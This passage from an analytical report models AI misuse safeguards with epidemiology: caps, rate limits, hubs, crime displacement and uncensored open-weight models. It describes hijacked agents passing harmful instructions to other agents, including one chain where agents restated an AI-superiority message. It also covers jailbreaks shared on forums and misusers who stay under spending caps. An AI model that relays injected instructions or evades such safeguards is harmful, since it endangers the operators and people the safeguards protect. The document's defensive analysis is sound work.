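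When estimating s, testers should therefore weight incidents by the harm they cause. The safeguard in this example makes 99.9% of incidents much milder, but its s is below 1%.

Reducing the number of incidents also lowers the risk of a catastrophe, but perhaps not by enough. If each incident has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming catastrophic, a year with 1,000 incidents has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Halving the number to 500 lowers the chance only to 39%, and getting it below 1% requires cutting the number to about 10. A cap on the harm from each incident would remove the risk regardless of the number of incidents, if the cap always held.

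Real caps can fail. If a cap fails in one of every ten incidents that would otherwise be catastrophic, it prevents 90% of catastrophes. That is better than the 77% reduction the leaky safeguard achieved at an R0 of 0.8, but a cap that fails in three of ten would be worse, preventing only 70%. An attacker who finds a way around the cap may be able to defeat it everywhere at once. If the limit is $500 per account, an attacker can steal $500 from each of 1,000 accounts, so the operator also needs a limit on total losses.

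Some harms can't be capped after they begin. Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage may become permanent if a harmful process goes unchecked even briefly. For harms like these, remedies can reduce the death toll, but most of the reduction in harm has to come from prevention.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed knowledge

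Some safeguards fit neither category neatly. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (the files needed to run it) anyone could download. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that, to limit misuse, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the environments in which the model learned by trial and error, while trying to preserve its general coding skills.

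In Moonshot's tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the removals. If we treat each task as an attempted attack, the removals lowered the chance of success by about 10%, so e is about 0.10. Even if every deployment carried such a safeguard, it could end chains of misuse only if R0 was below about 1.12. The difference is smaller for an attacker who can try several flaws. With two flaws and independent chances, the model with the removals would succeed at least once 96% of the time, and the version without them 99%.

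The removals could be more useful as a therapeutic safeguard. If the model lost mainly the skills needed for the most destructive attacks, the average harm per attack might fall by much more than 10%. A count of solved tasks can't show this, because a minor flaw counts as much as one that could shut down a hospital.

Later tests make a low ceiling on harm seem unlikely. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first downloadable model to perform about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range. Running the unfiltered version on the same ranges would show how much the removals helped with longer attacks.

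The estimate of e also depends on which model the new one is compared with. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3% of the tasks. Replacing Kimi K3 with the new model would therefore make attacks more likely to succeed, despite the safeguard. DeepSeek's downloadable model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%, so a hacker could avoid the safeguard by switching to it.

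Every downloaded copy starts out with the removals, but Moonshot can do little to monitor those copies, update their safeguards or restrict access. It can't shut the model down after an incident, so limiting the harm falls to the people who run the copies and the organisations that attackers target.

### Limits that act on both the chance and the harm

A rate limit, which restricts how many requests a user can make in a given time, is both leaky and therapeutic. With the earlier filter that stops 95% of attempts, a person willing to try for one day has a 92% chance of getting through if the limit is 50 requests a day. Lowering the limit to 10 reduces that chance to 40%, so e is 57%. Someone who gets through can also obtain only a fifth as many harmful answers each day. If harm is proportional to the number of answers, s is 80%, and the two effects together cut the expected harm by about 91%,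 before counting any incidents that others would have copied.

Most of this benefit disappears if the person is patient. After five days at the lower limit, they have made 50 attempts and are again 92% likely to have succeeded. The limit has delayed them by four days, which is useful only if the operator notices the attempts or fixes the weakness in that time.

Fast shut-off and permission limits can also reduce spread, even though they act only after an incident has started. In the earlier example, an infected agent meets five others and infects half of them, so R0 is 2.5. Shutting the agent down in a third of the time lowers the number it meets to about 1.7 and R to 0.83, which ends the chain. Forbidding it to message other agents lowers the number it meets to zero, if it also can't reach them through shared files. A spending limit doesn't change how many agents it meets, so it reduces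 what each infected agent can steal but not how many agents become infected.

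## When milder incidents lead to more of them

Making an incident milder may change how many others it causes, although the calculations for therapeutic safeguards assumed that it doesn't. A person with a mild cold goes to work and infects colleagues, while one with a severe cold stays in bed. Similarly, a small theft by a hijacked AI agent might continue for weeks before anyone notices, while a large one sets off an alarm within minutes.

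A therapeutic safeguard can still do more good than harm if it increases spread a little. Suppose the whole fleet carries a safeguard that reduces the harm of each incident by a fraction s, but raises the average number of further incidents from R to R′, both below 1. Total harm is a × h / (1 − R) without the safeguard and a × h × (1 − s) / (1 − R′) with it. The two are equal when

R′ = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − R)

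The table gives this break-even value for some illustrative cases.

| R without the safeguard | Break-even R′ when s is 50% | Break-even R′ when s is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

If misuse hardly spreads to begin with, a safeguard that removes 80% of the harm is worth having unless it makes misuse spread far more. But if R is already 0.9, an increase of 0.08 cancels the whole benefit.

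### Vaccines that lengthen an infection

HIV researchers have debated this problem for vaccines that slow the disease and so give infected people more time to infect others.

Let g be the "fitness ratio", the number of people whom an infected vaccinated person infects, divided by the number whom an infected unvaccinated person infects. If the vaccine also prevents a fraction e of infections, each case in a fully vaccinated population leads to R0 × (1 − e) × g others. The vaccine makes the epidemic worse if this is more than R0, which happens when

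g > 1 / (1 − e)

The limit is 1.11 for a vaccine that prevents 10% of infections, 1.33 at 25%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%.

Suppose an unvaccinated person with HIV is infectious for 8 years, and a vaccinated person is infectious for 12 years but infects 20% fewer people each year. Then g is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If the vaccine prevents 10% of infections, vaccinating everyone multiplies R0 by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so an R0 of 2 rises to 2.16. If it prevents 25%, R0 falls to 1.8. When a vaccine prevents too few infections to offset a g above 1, each additional vaccination raises R.

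The danger is limited because people eventually stop taking new sexual partners. In one set of assumptions, people stop after 30 years on average, and AIDS develops after 10. An infected person then spreads the virus for an average of 7.5 years without the vaccine and at most 30 with it, four times as long. So a vaccine that cuts transmission per partnership by three quarters can't make the epidemic worse, however long it extends life, unless people also change their behavior.

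Critics replied that people with less virus in their blood tend to live longer but infect fewer people each year. Using data from patients followed over time, they estimated that people with short and long life expectancies infect about the same number of others in total. If so, a vaccine that slows the disease would barely change R0, but it could delay the peak of an epidemic by decades. The researchers who had raised the concern answered that they had shown what could happen, not what was likely, and that trials would need to measure how much virus levels fall to settle the matter.

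Some models exclude the problem by assumption. Hollingsworth, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Mitigation Strategies for Pandemic Influenza A*, note that an imperfect vaccine can increase infections if it makes infected people less infectious but keeps them infectious for longer. They then assume that the influenza vaccine they model doesn't change the length of infection.

### Marek's disease

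The best experimental evidence comes from a study of chickens, in which Read and colleagues tested whether a vaccine that keeps birds alive without stopping infection helps the deadliest strains of Marek's disease virus spread.

In their first experiment, they infected groups of 20 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated birds with one of five strains. The mildest killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months, and the two deadliest killed all of them within 10 days. Few vaccinated birds died. At any given time, vaccinated birds shed less virus than unvaccinated ones with the same strain, but for much longer. Vaccination reduced the total amount of virus each bird shed for the mildest strain, but increased it by several orders of magnitude for the deadliest.

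The second experiment tested whether this extra virus infected other birds. The researchers housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated companions and repeated this for three strains.

| Strain | Companions of unvaccinated infected birds | Companions of vaccinated infected birds |
|---|---|---|
| The two deadliest | None caught the virus | All caught it and died |
| A slightly less deadly one | All caught it and died | All caught it, typically nine days sooner, and died |

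Unvaccinated birds with the deadliest strains died before they could shed much virus, but vaccinated birds lived for 30 days or more, long enough to infect every companion. Antibodies that chicks inherited from vaccinated hens had a similar effect. In a later experiment with commercial chickens, vaccinated companions also caught the deadliest strain and stayed infectious about two weeks longer than unvaccinated ones.

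These experiments show that vaccination can keep the deadliest strains in circulation, but not that it created them. Marek's disease was already becoming more severe before the first vaccine appeared in 1970, and Read and colleagues list other possible causes, such as crowding and the shorter lives of farmed chickens. They also point out that vaccination has greatly reduced the industry's losses despite the deadlier virus.

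### Why the effect may be rare

In *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, Bull and Antia (2022) find no sign of a comparable increase in severity after almost a century of human vaccination, except possibly a minor one in whooping cough. They give two main reasons to expect the effect to be uncommon.

First, the theory requires death to be what limits a virus's spread. Kennedy (2023), in *Death is overrated*, calculates that if a disease kills one in 1,000 infected people, its death rate would have to rise at least tenfold to cancel the advantage of spreading 1% faster. Something else must therefore keep such diseases mild. Kennedy suggests it is usually detection, because people who notice they are ill stay at home, or others avoid them. Killing 1% of hosts reduces a disease's transmission by about 1%, whereas keeping people at home for one day of a five-day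 infection reduces it by about 20%.

Bull and Antia's other reason is that a virus can overcome a vaccine without becoming more dangerous. A virus that grows faster to make up for partial immunity does more damage to unvaccinated hosts, but one that changes so that the immune system no longer recognises it may harm them no more than before. Most known cases of resistance to drugs or immunity are of the second kind.

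Chicken farms also favor deadly strains. The birds are crowded, short-lived, genetically alike and nearly all vaccinated, and virus in the dust stays infectious after a bird dies. Bull and Antia still don't consider the case fully explained.

A vaccine that lets infection through can even make the disease milder in unvaccinated animals that catch it from vaccinated ones. Bailey, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence*, placed groups of 15 unvaccinated chickens with three infected birds for two days. Almost every chicken caught Marek's disease whether or not the infected birds were vaccinated. But 98% of those infected by unvaccinated birds developed symptoms, compared with 53% of those infected by vaccinated birds. The first group also died at about six times the rate of the second. Vaccinated birds carried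 less virus, so they probably passed on a smaller dose, and the chickens they infected carried less virus too.

This result is compatible with those of Read and colleagues. Bailey and colleagues used a less deadly strain and fixed contact at two days, so the longer lives of vaccinated birds gave them no extra opportunities to infect others. A full comparison would have to count both the smaller dose at each contact and the larger number of contacts.

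### When protection encourages risk

The effects described so far would occur even if nobody changed their behavior. Protection can also make people willing to take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In standard economic models, risk compensation weakens a vaccine's benefit but does not make everyone worse off, because people stop adding risky contacts once each one is as dangerous as it was before the vaccine.

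*Go Big or Go Home* (Talamàs and Vohra, 2018) constructs a case in which a free, safe and partly effective vaccine harms everyone. The argument has five premises.

1. People gain from risky partnerships, and an infection costs them more than a second partner is worth.
2. They choose particular partners, and a partnership needs the consent of both.
3. Anyone can catch the infection from outside, and each partnership may pass it on.
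4. People consider their own risk when they choose partners but ignore the risk they create for others.
5. One risky partnership can make another less risky.

The last premise is the least obvious. Suppose Ann and Bob are partners, and so are Chloé and Dane. If Bob and Chloé become partners, an infection in one couple may spread to the other. But if Ann and Dane are already partners, an infection in one couple has probably reached the other, so Bob and Chloé's partnership adds less risk.

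Now suppose a vaccine slightly lowers the chance that a partnership transmits the infection. A second partner is now just worth the risk, and each new partnership makes the next more attractive. The four people end up with two partners each.

In the paper's numerical example, this happens when the chance of transmission drops below a threshold a little under one half. By the paper's formulas, each person's chance of infection then jumps from about 34% to 49%. The benefit of a second partner doesn't make up for this, so everyone is worse off. Nobody gains by returning to one partner while the others keep two, because the others' partnerships still connect them to the infection. In this example, a vaccine that cut transmission by more than about 13% from the threshold would leave everyone better off, even with two partners each.

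The argument applies equally to a treatment that only makes infection less severe, since this also makes a second partner worth the risk. But it only holds for a population close to the threshold. Talamàs and Vohra (2020), in *Free and perfectly safe but only partially effective vaccines can harm everyone*, extend the result to larger groups and show that the harm disappears when people meet at random, as long as the risk of infection isn't extreme.

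The evidence that people take more risks after gaining protection is mixed. In *Will HIV Vaccination Reshape HIV Risk Behavior Networks?*, rural drug users said how they would behave after getting an HIV vaccine. Those intentions, if carried out, would add 14 risky relationships to their network and remove 4. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* found no increase in risk-taking among people in a trial of a daily pill that prevents HIV. But participants didn't know whether they had the drug or a placebo, so they had less reason to feel protected than people who know they are taking it. *HIV Preventive Measures’ Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, a review of research in West and Central Africa, found signs of riskier behavior with such pills.

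Riskier behavior by people who feel protected, known as risk compensation, need not cancel the benefit of the protection. *The Potential Impact of Preventive HIV Vaccines in China* estimated that a vaccine would avert 23% of infections over ten years with no risk compensation and 18% in the worst case. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) argues that worries about risk compensation partly reflect moral judgements about sex, and that health services should focus on what people need.

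### Small incidents that nobody notices

Kennedy's point about detection suggests how a limit on harm could increase AI misuse. Suppose an incident that nobody notices leads to 1.5 others on average. Operators notice 80% of incidents, and their response prevents 75% of the further incidents that each of those would have caused. R is then

1.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.6

With 10 independent incidents a month, each doing one unit of harm, total harm is 25 units. Operators then add a spending limit that makes each incident 80% less harmful but also harder to notice.

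| Share of incidents noticed | R | Incidents per month | Monthly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, no spending limit | 0.60 | 25 | 25 |
| 80%, with the limit | 0.60 | 25 | 5 |
| 60%, with the limit | 0.83 | 57 | 11 |
| 50%, with the limit | 0.94 | 160 | 32 |

The limit is still worthwhile if operators notice 60% of incidents, but it increases total harm if they notice only 50%. If they notice fewer than about 44%, R exceeds 1 and the number of incidents grows without end.

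For this to happen, operators would have to discover misuse mainly through the damage it does, for example when a customer complains about missing money. If they find it by checking what agents write to one another, the size of the theft makes little difference to whether they catch it. Their response would also have to stop the spread, which is more likely for a hijacked agent than for a jailbreak that is already public. Nobody seems to have measured how detection varies with the size of an AI incident, so this mechanism is conjecture.

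### Operators who relax other defences

An operator that has reduced the damage each incident of misuse can do may see less need for a filter that annoys legitimate customers. When R0 is 0.8, a filter that halves the chance of each incident cuts total harm by five sixths, for example from 50 units a month to 8.3. Also making each incident 80% less severe cuts the total to 1.7 units. But if the operator switches off the filter when it adds the severity reduction, total harm rises from 8.3 units a month to 10.

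*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites a review by Hedlund that identified four factors influencing risk compensation: how visible a safety measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behavior, and how much control they have. All four could apply to a company that runs AI agents. It can see the cap in its own settings, may trust it, loses sales when filters block harmless requests, and can often change the filters itself.

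The evidence from AI consists of arguments and models. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that safety features can lead operators to behave more riskily, citing older work on technologies such as seatbelts. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of companies that create general-purpose AI and specialists that adapt it. In the model, weak safety rules for the specialists alone can backfire, while suitable rules for both groups improve safety and performance. Neither paper measures what operators do after adding a safeguard.

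Talamàs and Vohra's mechanism would apply only if companies chose which other companies' agents theirs can communicate with, a cap made extra connections seem worth the risk, and each company ignored the danger its connections create for others. That could happen where agents trade or share data, but this too is conjecture.

*AI Safety* (2024) makes a related argument about the whole field, comparing safety measures to chalk that helps a climber get higher before falling. If an AI system keeps growing more powerful and a safeguard only postpones its first failure, that failure will do more damage. But a safeguard might prevent the failure altogether, or people might use the extra time to prepare for it.

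### Misusers who adapt to what survives

The most direct AI evidence of a link between severity and spread comes from the self-spreading messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied. Harmful messages spread less well, and some lost their original content along the way but could still spread. One chain began with a message proclaiming the superiority of artificial minds. By the later hand-offs, an agent said only that it was waiting for instructions and might write some monitoring scripts. The agents had mixed the ideology with their ordinary instructions to be helpful and restated it in terms that other agents accepted more easily.

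A safeguard that removed only the most harmful part of such a message might therefore help the rest to spread, though the researchers did not test one. Their results also show that messages can keep their content if they include an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word, so messages often grow milder but not always.

People who misuse AI could adapt on purpose. If a bank freezes any agent that spends more than $500, thieves may settle on taking $400 at a time and share their methods with others. Bull and Antia's distinction between evading a safeguard and compensating for it applies here. A thief who finds a way around the limit is no more dangerous to systems without one, but a thief who compensates by attacking ten times as many accounts may use the same faster method against unprotected systems, where each theft is larger.

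For AI misuse to follow the pattern of Marek's disease, severe attacks would already have to be dying out because they provoke a quick response. The safeguard would also have to keep such attacks going by hiding their severity on protected systems, from which they could spread to unprotected ones. No published case appears to show this sequence.

### Limits that also reduce spread

A limit on harm can instead make misuse less contagious. In the earlier example of fast shut-off, stopping a hijacked agent in a third of the time gives a fitness ratio of about 0.33 if the agent spreads its instructions at a steady rate.

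The size of the benefit depends on how quickly an agent spreads harmful instructions and how soon an operator stops it. An agent that contacts all its teammates in the first minute has already done most of its spreading when an operator stops it an hour later. Kennedy notes the same limitation for diseases that people pass on before they have symptoms. Measuring how quickly real agents spread harmful instructions would show how soon operators need to shut them off.

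Permission limits can make further attacks harder as well as reduce the damage from the first. For example, a hijacked agent that can't read stored passwords can't use them against the next system. Vaccinated chickens similarly passed on a smaller dose, but the size of the effect in AI systems is unknown.

A smaller payoff can also discourage imitators. In the earlier example, each attempt cost $10 and had a 5% chance of success, so a success cost $200 on average. Cutting the prize from $2,000 to $500 would not by itself deter someone who cares only about average profit. If a filter also lowers the chance of success to 1.5%, a success costs about $667. That is less than the original prize but more than the capped one, so the attack is unprofitable only when the filter and the cap are combined. This works only on people who want money and know about the cap, since someone who wants attention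 or revenge may not care.

Smaller incidents probably attract less publicity, which may be why Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion among shootings with few deaths. This is weak evidence about AI, and nobody appears to have compared imitation after large and small AI incidents.

Severity can both limit and increase spread. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to research that Kennedy cites, people with symptoms cut their daily contacts by 75% but still caused two thirds of transmission. A serious AI incident may likewise alert operators and attract imitators, so making it milder would reduce both effects.

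An operator could test which effect is larger by giving a spending limit to a randomly chosen half of its agents and tracing the further incidents that each one causes. If each incident leads to an average of 0.5 others without the limit and 0.6 with it, the fitness ratio is 1.2. A limit that removes 80% of the harm would still be well worth keeping, because R′ is 0.6 and the break-even value is 0.9. The test would miss anyone who copied the method on another company's system, so the operator would need to look for those cases separately.

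## When contact is not random: hubs, clusters and misusers who choose their target

The threshold formula assumes that an incident is equally likely to lead to any deployment in the fleet. In real networks, some AI agents exchange messages with hundreds of others and most with only a few. People who misuse AI also choose which systems they use, and someone refused by a safeguarded chatbot can look for one without safeguards.

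### Hubs

Suppose 100 agents exchange messages, 95 of them with 2 others each and 5 with 40 others each. A harmful message has a 10% chance of passing along each connection. Messages reach the five hubs more often because more connections lead to them. The hubs hold 200 of the 390 connection ends, so the average agent that a message reaches has about 21.5 connections, and R0 is about 2.15. Averaging over all 100 agents instead would give 3.9 connections and an R0 of 0.39, which is too low.

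In general, if agents have different numbers of connections, k, and a message passes along each connection with chance p, then

R0 = p × (average of k²) / (average of k)

Squaring k gives hubs extra weight, since a hub is more likely to catch the message and can also pass it to more agents.

In this example, a perfect safeguard placed on agents at random would have to cover about 53% of the fleet. If the operator protected the five hubs first, R would fall below 0.2 at 5% coverage, because the remaining agents have two connections each.

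In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated the same effect in much larger networks. In their model, an infected node transmits the infection 0.25 times on average along each connection, then recovers and can catch it again. They compared two networks whose nodes have six connections on average. In one, the even network, nearly all nodes have about six. In the other, a "scale-free" network, most nodes have few connections and a handful have a great many.

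| Network | Nodes protected | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Even | At random | About 39% |
| Scale-free | At random | Approaches 100% as the network grows |
| Scale-free | Hubs first | About 16% |

For the even network, R0 is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the simple formula gives a threshold of 33%, close to the simulated one. Protecting the best-connected nodes first made no difference in that network. In the scale-free network, random protection works less well as the network grows, because larger networks have larger hubs. The paper's approximate formula gives a threshold of about 71% for 10,000 nodes and 81% for a million.

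An operator can also protect a larger share of the nodes that have more connections. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a later review, the infection dies out if the protected share of nodes with k connections is at least 1 − 1/(λk), where λ is the average number of transmissions along each connection. This is the ordinary threshold formula with λk in place of R0. When λ is 0.25, the formula requires protecting 33% of nodes with 6 connections and 90% of those with 40, but none of those with 4 or fewer. In the scale-free network above, this comes to about 19% of all nodes.

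Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also ran their model on a map of the real Internet with 6,313 points. Protecting a random quarter of the points cut the level of infection by less than half, while protecting a very small number of hubs eliminated the infection. But they point out that no organisation could choose the Internet's hubs and secure them. They also suggest that hubs help explain why computer viruses typically survived for 10 to 14 months, even though antivirus software could detect them within days or weeks.

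A company that runs its own agents can identify hubs more easily, because its logs show which agents exchange the most messages. Typical hubs would be an agent that assigns work to others, or a file that many agents read. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculate from published attack rates that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read, even if those agents run the most resistant of the leading models in one set of tests. Hubs need strong safeguards, because a leaky safeguard faces many more attempts there than elsewhere.

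When people copy jailbreaks from each other, the hubs are forums and accounts with large audiences. An AI company can't install a safeguard on a forum, but it can watch the forum and patch its models against each jailbreak soon after someone posts it.

### Unprotected clusters

Misuse can also keep spreading when average coverage is high if the deployments without safeguards mostly interact with one another. This might happen if one company connects hundreds of its own agents and protects none of them.

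Suppose 90% of a fleet carries a safeguard with 90% efficacy, and R0 is 3. With random contact, R is 3 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.57, and chains of incidents soon end. Now suppose that every deployment has 60% of its contacts within its own group, safeguarded or unsafeguarded, and spreads the other 40% at random over the whole fleet. An unsafeguarded deployment then has 64% of its contacts with other unsafeguarded ones (the 60%, plus a tenth of the remaining 40%). Each incident there causes 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 more in the same group. The other three combinations follow in the same way:

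| | Caused by one incident in a safeguarded deployment | Caused by one incident in an unsafeguarded deployment |
|---|---|---|
| New incidents in safeguarded deployments | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| New incidents in unsafeguarded deployments | 0.12 | 1.92 |

Epidemiologists call this kind of table a next-generation matrix, because it converts the incidents in one round into those of the next. If we start with 100 incidents in unsafeguarded deployments, the next round has 192 there and 11 in safeguarded ones, and the round after that has 370 and 24. The growth per round soon settles at 1.93, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the R of the whole fleet. Average coverage and efficacy are the same as before, yet incidents now nearly double each round. In this example, R passes 1 once more than about 23% of each deployment's contacts are set aside for its own group.

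The matrix also shows that extending the safeguard to the cluster would reduce R more than improving it where it is already installed. Making the safeguard perfect in the 90% of deployments that already carry it would lower R only from 1.93 to 1.92. Installing the existing, imperfect safeguard in 54% of the cluster would bring R just below 1, although it would raise fleet-wide coverage by only about five percentage points.

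### Fleets that share one model

Differences between models can slow a harmful message the same way a safeguard does, a protection that a fleet built on a single model lacks. In the earlier example, R0 is 2.5. If the message works only on agents that run one particular model, and those agents are scattered at random, R is 1.25 when they make up half the fleet and 0.63 when they make up a quarter.

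Running several models may help less than these figures suggest, because different models often make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena gave a fake news headline to three models managing an investment, one each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and all three sold everything. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made such decisions, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. The agents sold at the same time because they read the same headline and reacted in the same way, not because they infected one another.

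The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks never started in the 300 simulated runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts and loss limits that worked independently of the model prevented the crashes. When many agents share a weakness, such controls can therefore provide the variety the agents lack.

### Misusers who look elsewhere

A virus doesn't search for unvaccinated people, but a person who meets a safeguard can search for a system without one. Criminologists call this displacement. Let d be the share of blocked misusers who move to an unprotected system and succeed there. If incidents don't lead to further incidents, the share that safeguards prevent falls from f × e to

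f × e × (1 − d)

Suppose coverage and efficacy are both 90%, and 1,000 people try to misuse AI. Without displacement, the safeguards stop 810 of them, or 81%. If d is 80%, 648 of those 810 succeed elsewhere, and the safeguards prevent only 162 incidents, or 16%.

| Share of blocked misusers who move (d) | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 100% | 0% |

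Displacement also makes safeguards less effective at reducing spread, since R becomes R0 × (1 − f × e × (1 − d)), where d is the share of blocked misusers who move elsewhere. With an R0 of 3, R is 0.57 if none of them move and 2.5 if 80% do. R stays below 1 only if fewer than about 18% move.

The value of d falls as coverage rises, reaching zero when every system carries the safeguard and blocked misusers have nowhere to go. Suppose each blocked misuser checks 15 other systems at random and uses the first unprotected one. The chance that all 15 are protected is f¹⁵, so d is 1 − f¹⁵. The table applies this to a safeguard with 90% efficacy.

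| Coverage | d | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nearly 100% | Almost none |
| 90% | 79% | 17% |
| 95% | 54% | 40% |
| 99% | 14% | 77% |
| 100% | 0% | 90% |

In this example, raising coverage from zero to 90% prevents 17% of incidents, and raising it from 90% to 100% prevents another 73%. With random contact and no spread, each percentage point of coverage would prevent the same number of incidents.

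AI may not follow even this pattern, because one unprotected system can serve any number of people. A thief who steals an unlocked car leaves one fewer for the next thief, but a model remains available to others after someone downloads it. If misusers can easily find an unprotected model, d could stay high even when 99.9% of the fleet is protected.

### Hidden and visible protection

Research on car theft shows that displacement depends on whether criminals can see which targets are protected. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, with nothing on the outside to reveal it. Police can switch it on after a theft to find the car. Ayres and Levitt studied its effects in American cities in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998).

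For the individual owner, Lojack is purely therapeutic. It reduces the average loss from about $4,000 to $1,000 but does not make thieves less likely to take that particular car, according to NBER's research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). In this report's terms, s is 75%. But the devices also prevented thefts, because any car might contain one. Each year, central cities had one fewer theft for every three Lojacks installed. Police arrested thieves three times as often when the car had one, and in Los Angeles the device led them to 53 workshops that took stolen cars apart for resale.

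Very few cars needed to carry a Lojack. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) puts coverage in the American study at 1.5% to 2%. Owners received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so too few people bought Lojacks. The same problem discourages spending on preparations for AI misuse.

Ford installed Lojack in certain new models in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) estimates that the risk of theft for those cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22 a year, which makes d about 18%. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, perhaps because many thieves wanted parts for particular cars. The estimate is sensitive to method, since the paper's 2008 draft concluded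 that most of the thefts moved elsewhere.

Other crimes also seem to move less than one might expect. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting and found that displacement was uncommon. When it occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime. Sometimes crime also fell among people the measure did not cover. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

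These results may not carry over to AI, because a burglar has to travel to an unfamiliar street, whereas a user can switch chatbots in seconds. Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic, are a closer comparison. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened after police seized the 48 largest of these services, about half of those operating, in December 2022.

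More than half of the seized sites returned at new addresses, usually within a day. They attracted 80% to 90% less traffic than before, so most customers did not follow them. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had very little effect. The recovery in attacks suggests that many customers eventually found another service, although Vu and colleagues could not track individual people between sites.

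British police also set up fake attack services that warned anyone who registered. Like a hidden tracker, a fake service makes criminals less sure which targets are safe. Users of underground forums became more worried about getting caught, and some operators left the business. An earlier British campaign used search advertisements to tell people that buying attacks was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

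Most AI safeguards are visible to users, who learn from a refusal to try somewhere else. Quiet monitoring gives no such signal, and misusers who believed that any service might be monitored might hesitate to use any of them. But a system that never refuses may give the harmful answer before anyone intervenes.

### Open-weight models without safeguards

People who run a downloadable ("open-weight") model avoid the developer's filters. They can also alter the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and many then publish the altered version. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers.

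People uploaded about 89 newly altered models a month until an automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a good laptop, made up 41% of the total.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models. It classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or for writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate purposes too. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the surge in new models and coincided with improvements to a service that lets people install a model with one command. That suggests d depends more on how easy unprotected models are to use than on how many exist.

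The distribution network also has hubs. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Closing such accounts would slow the release of new copies more than closing others at random. But it would not remove copies that people have already downloaded or posted elsewhere, which is why 10a Labs considers the supply hard to shut down. 10a Labs counted files and applications, so its figures don't measure how many people use them or how much harm results.

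Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but not by much. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the gap at less than a year and shrinking. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts it at six months to a year for the best Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in AISI's hacking tests suggest a shorter gap of about four months.

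A weaker alternative makes displacement less harmful. Let w be the harm a displaced misuser does with the alternative, as a fraction of what they would have done with the system that blocked them. If harm is otherwise spread evenly over incidents, safeguards reduce it by

f × e × (1 − d × w)

With coverage and efficacy of 90% and a d of 80%, this is 16% if the alternative is as useful to the misuser, and 49% if it is half as useful. The value of w differs between kinds of misuse. Small models can already write convincing scam emails, so w is probably close to 1 for scams. For an attack that only the newest models can carry out, w may be near zero until open-weight models catch up.

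### Do safeguards still deter misusers?

Rescorla argues that safeguards can't stop sophisticated misusers, who can remove them from an open-weight model without making the model much less capable. The developer can't withdraw such a model after releasing it. At best, safeguards on closed models force these misusers to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results. He concludes that society should concentrate on the consequences of misuse, for example by securing software in hospitals and power grids and by restricting the materials for chemical weapons.

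The case for safeguards rests on users who are less motivated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, though it raises the same concern about highly motivated ones. Evidence on crime partly supports this view, since most measures that made crime harder did not simply move it elsewhere. The most capable open-weight models also need specialised hardware, which costs money to buy or rent.

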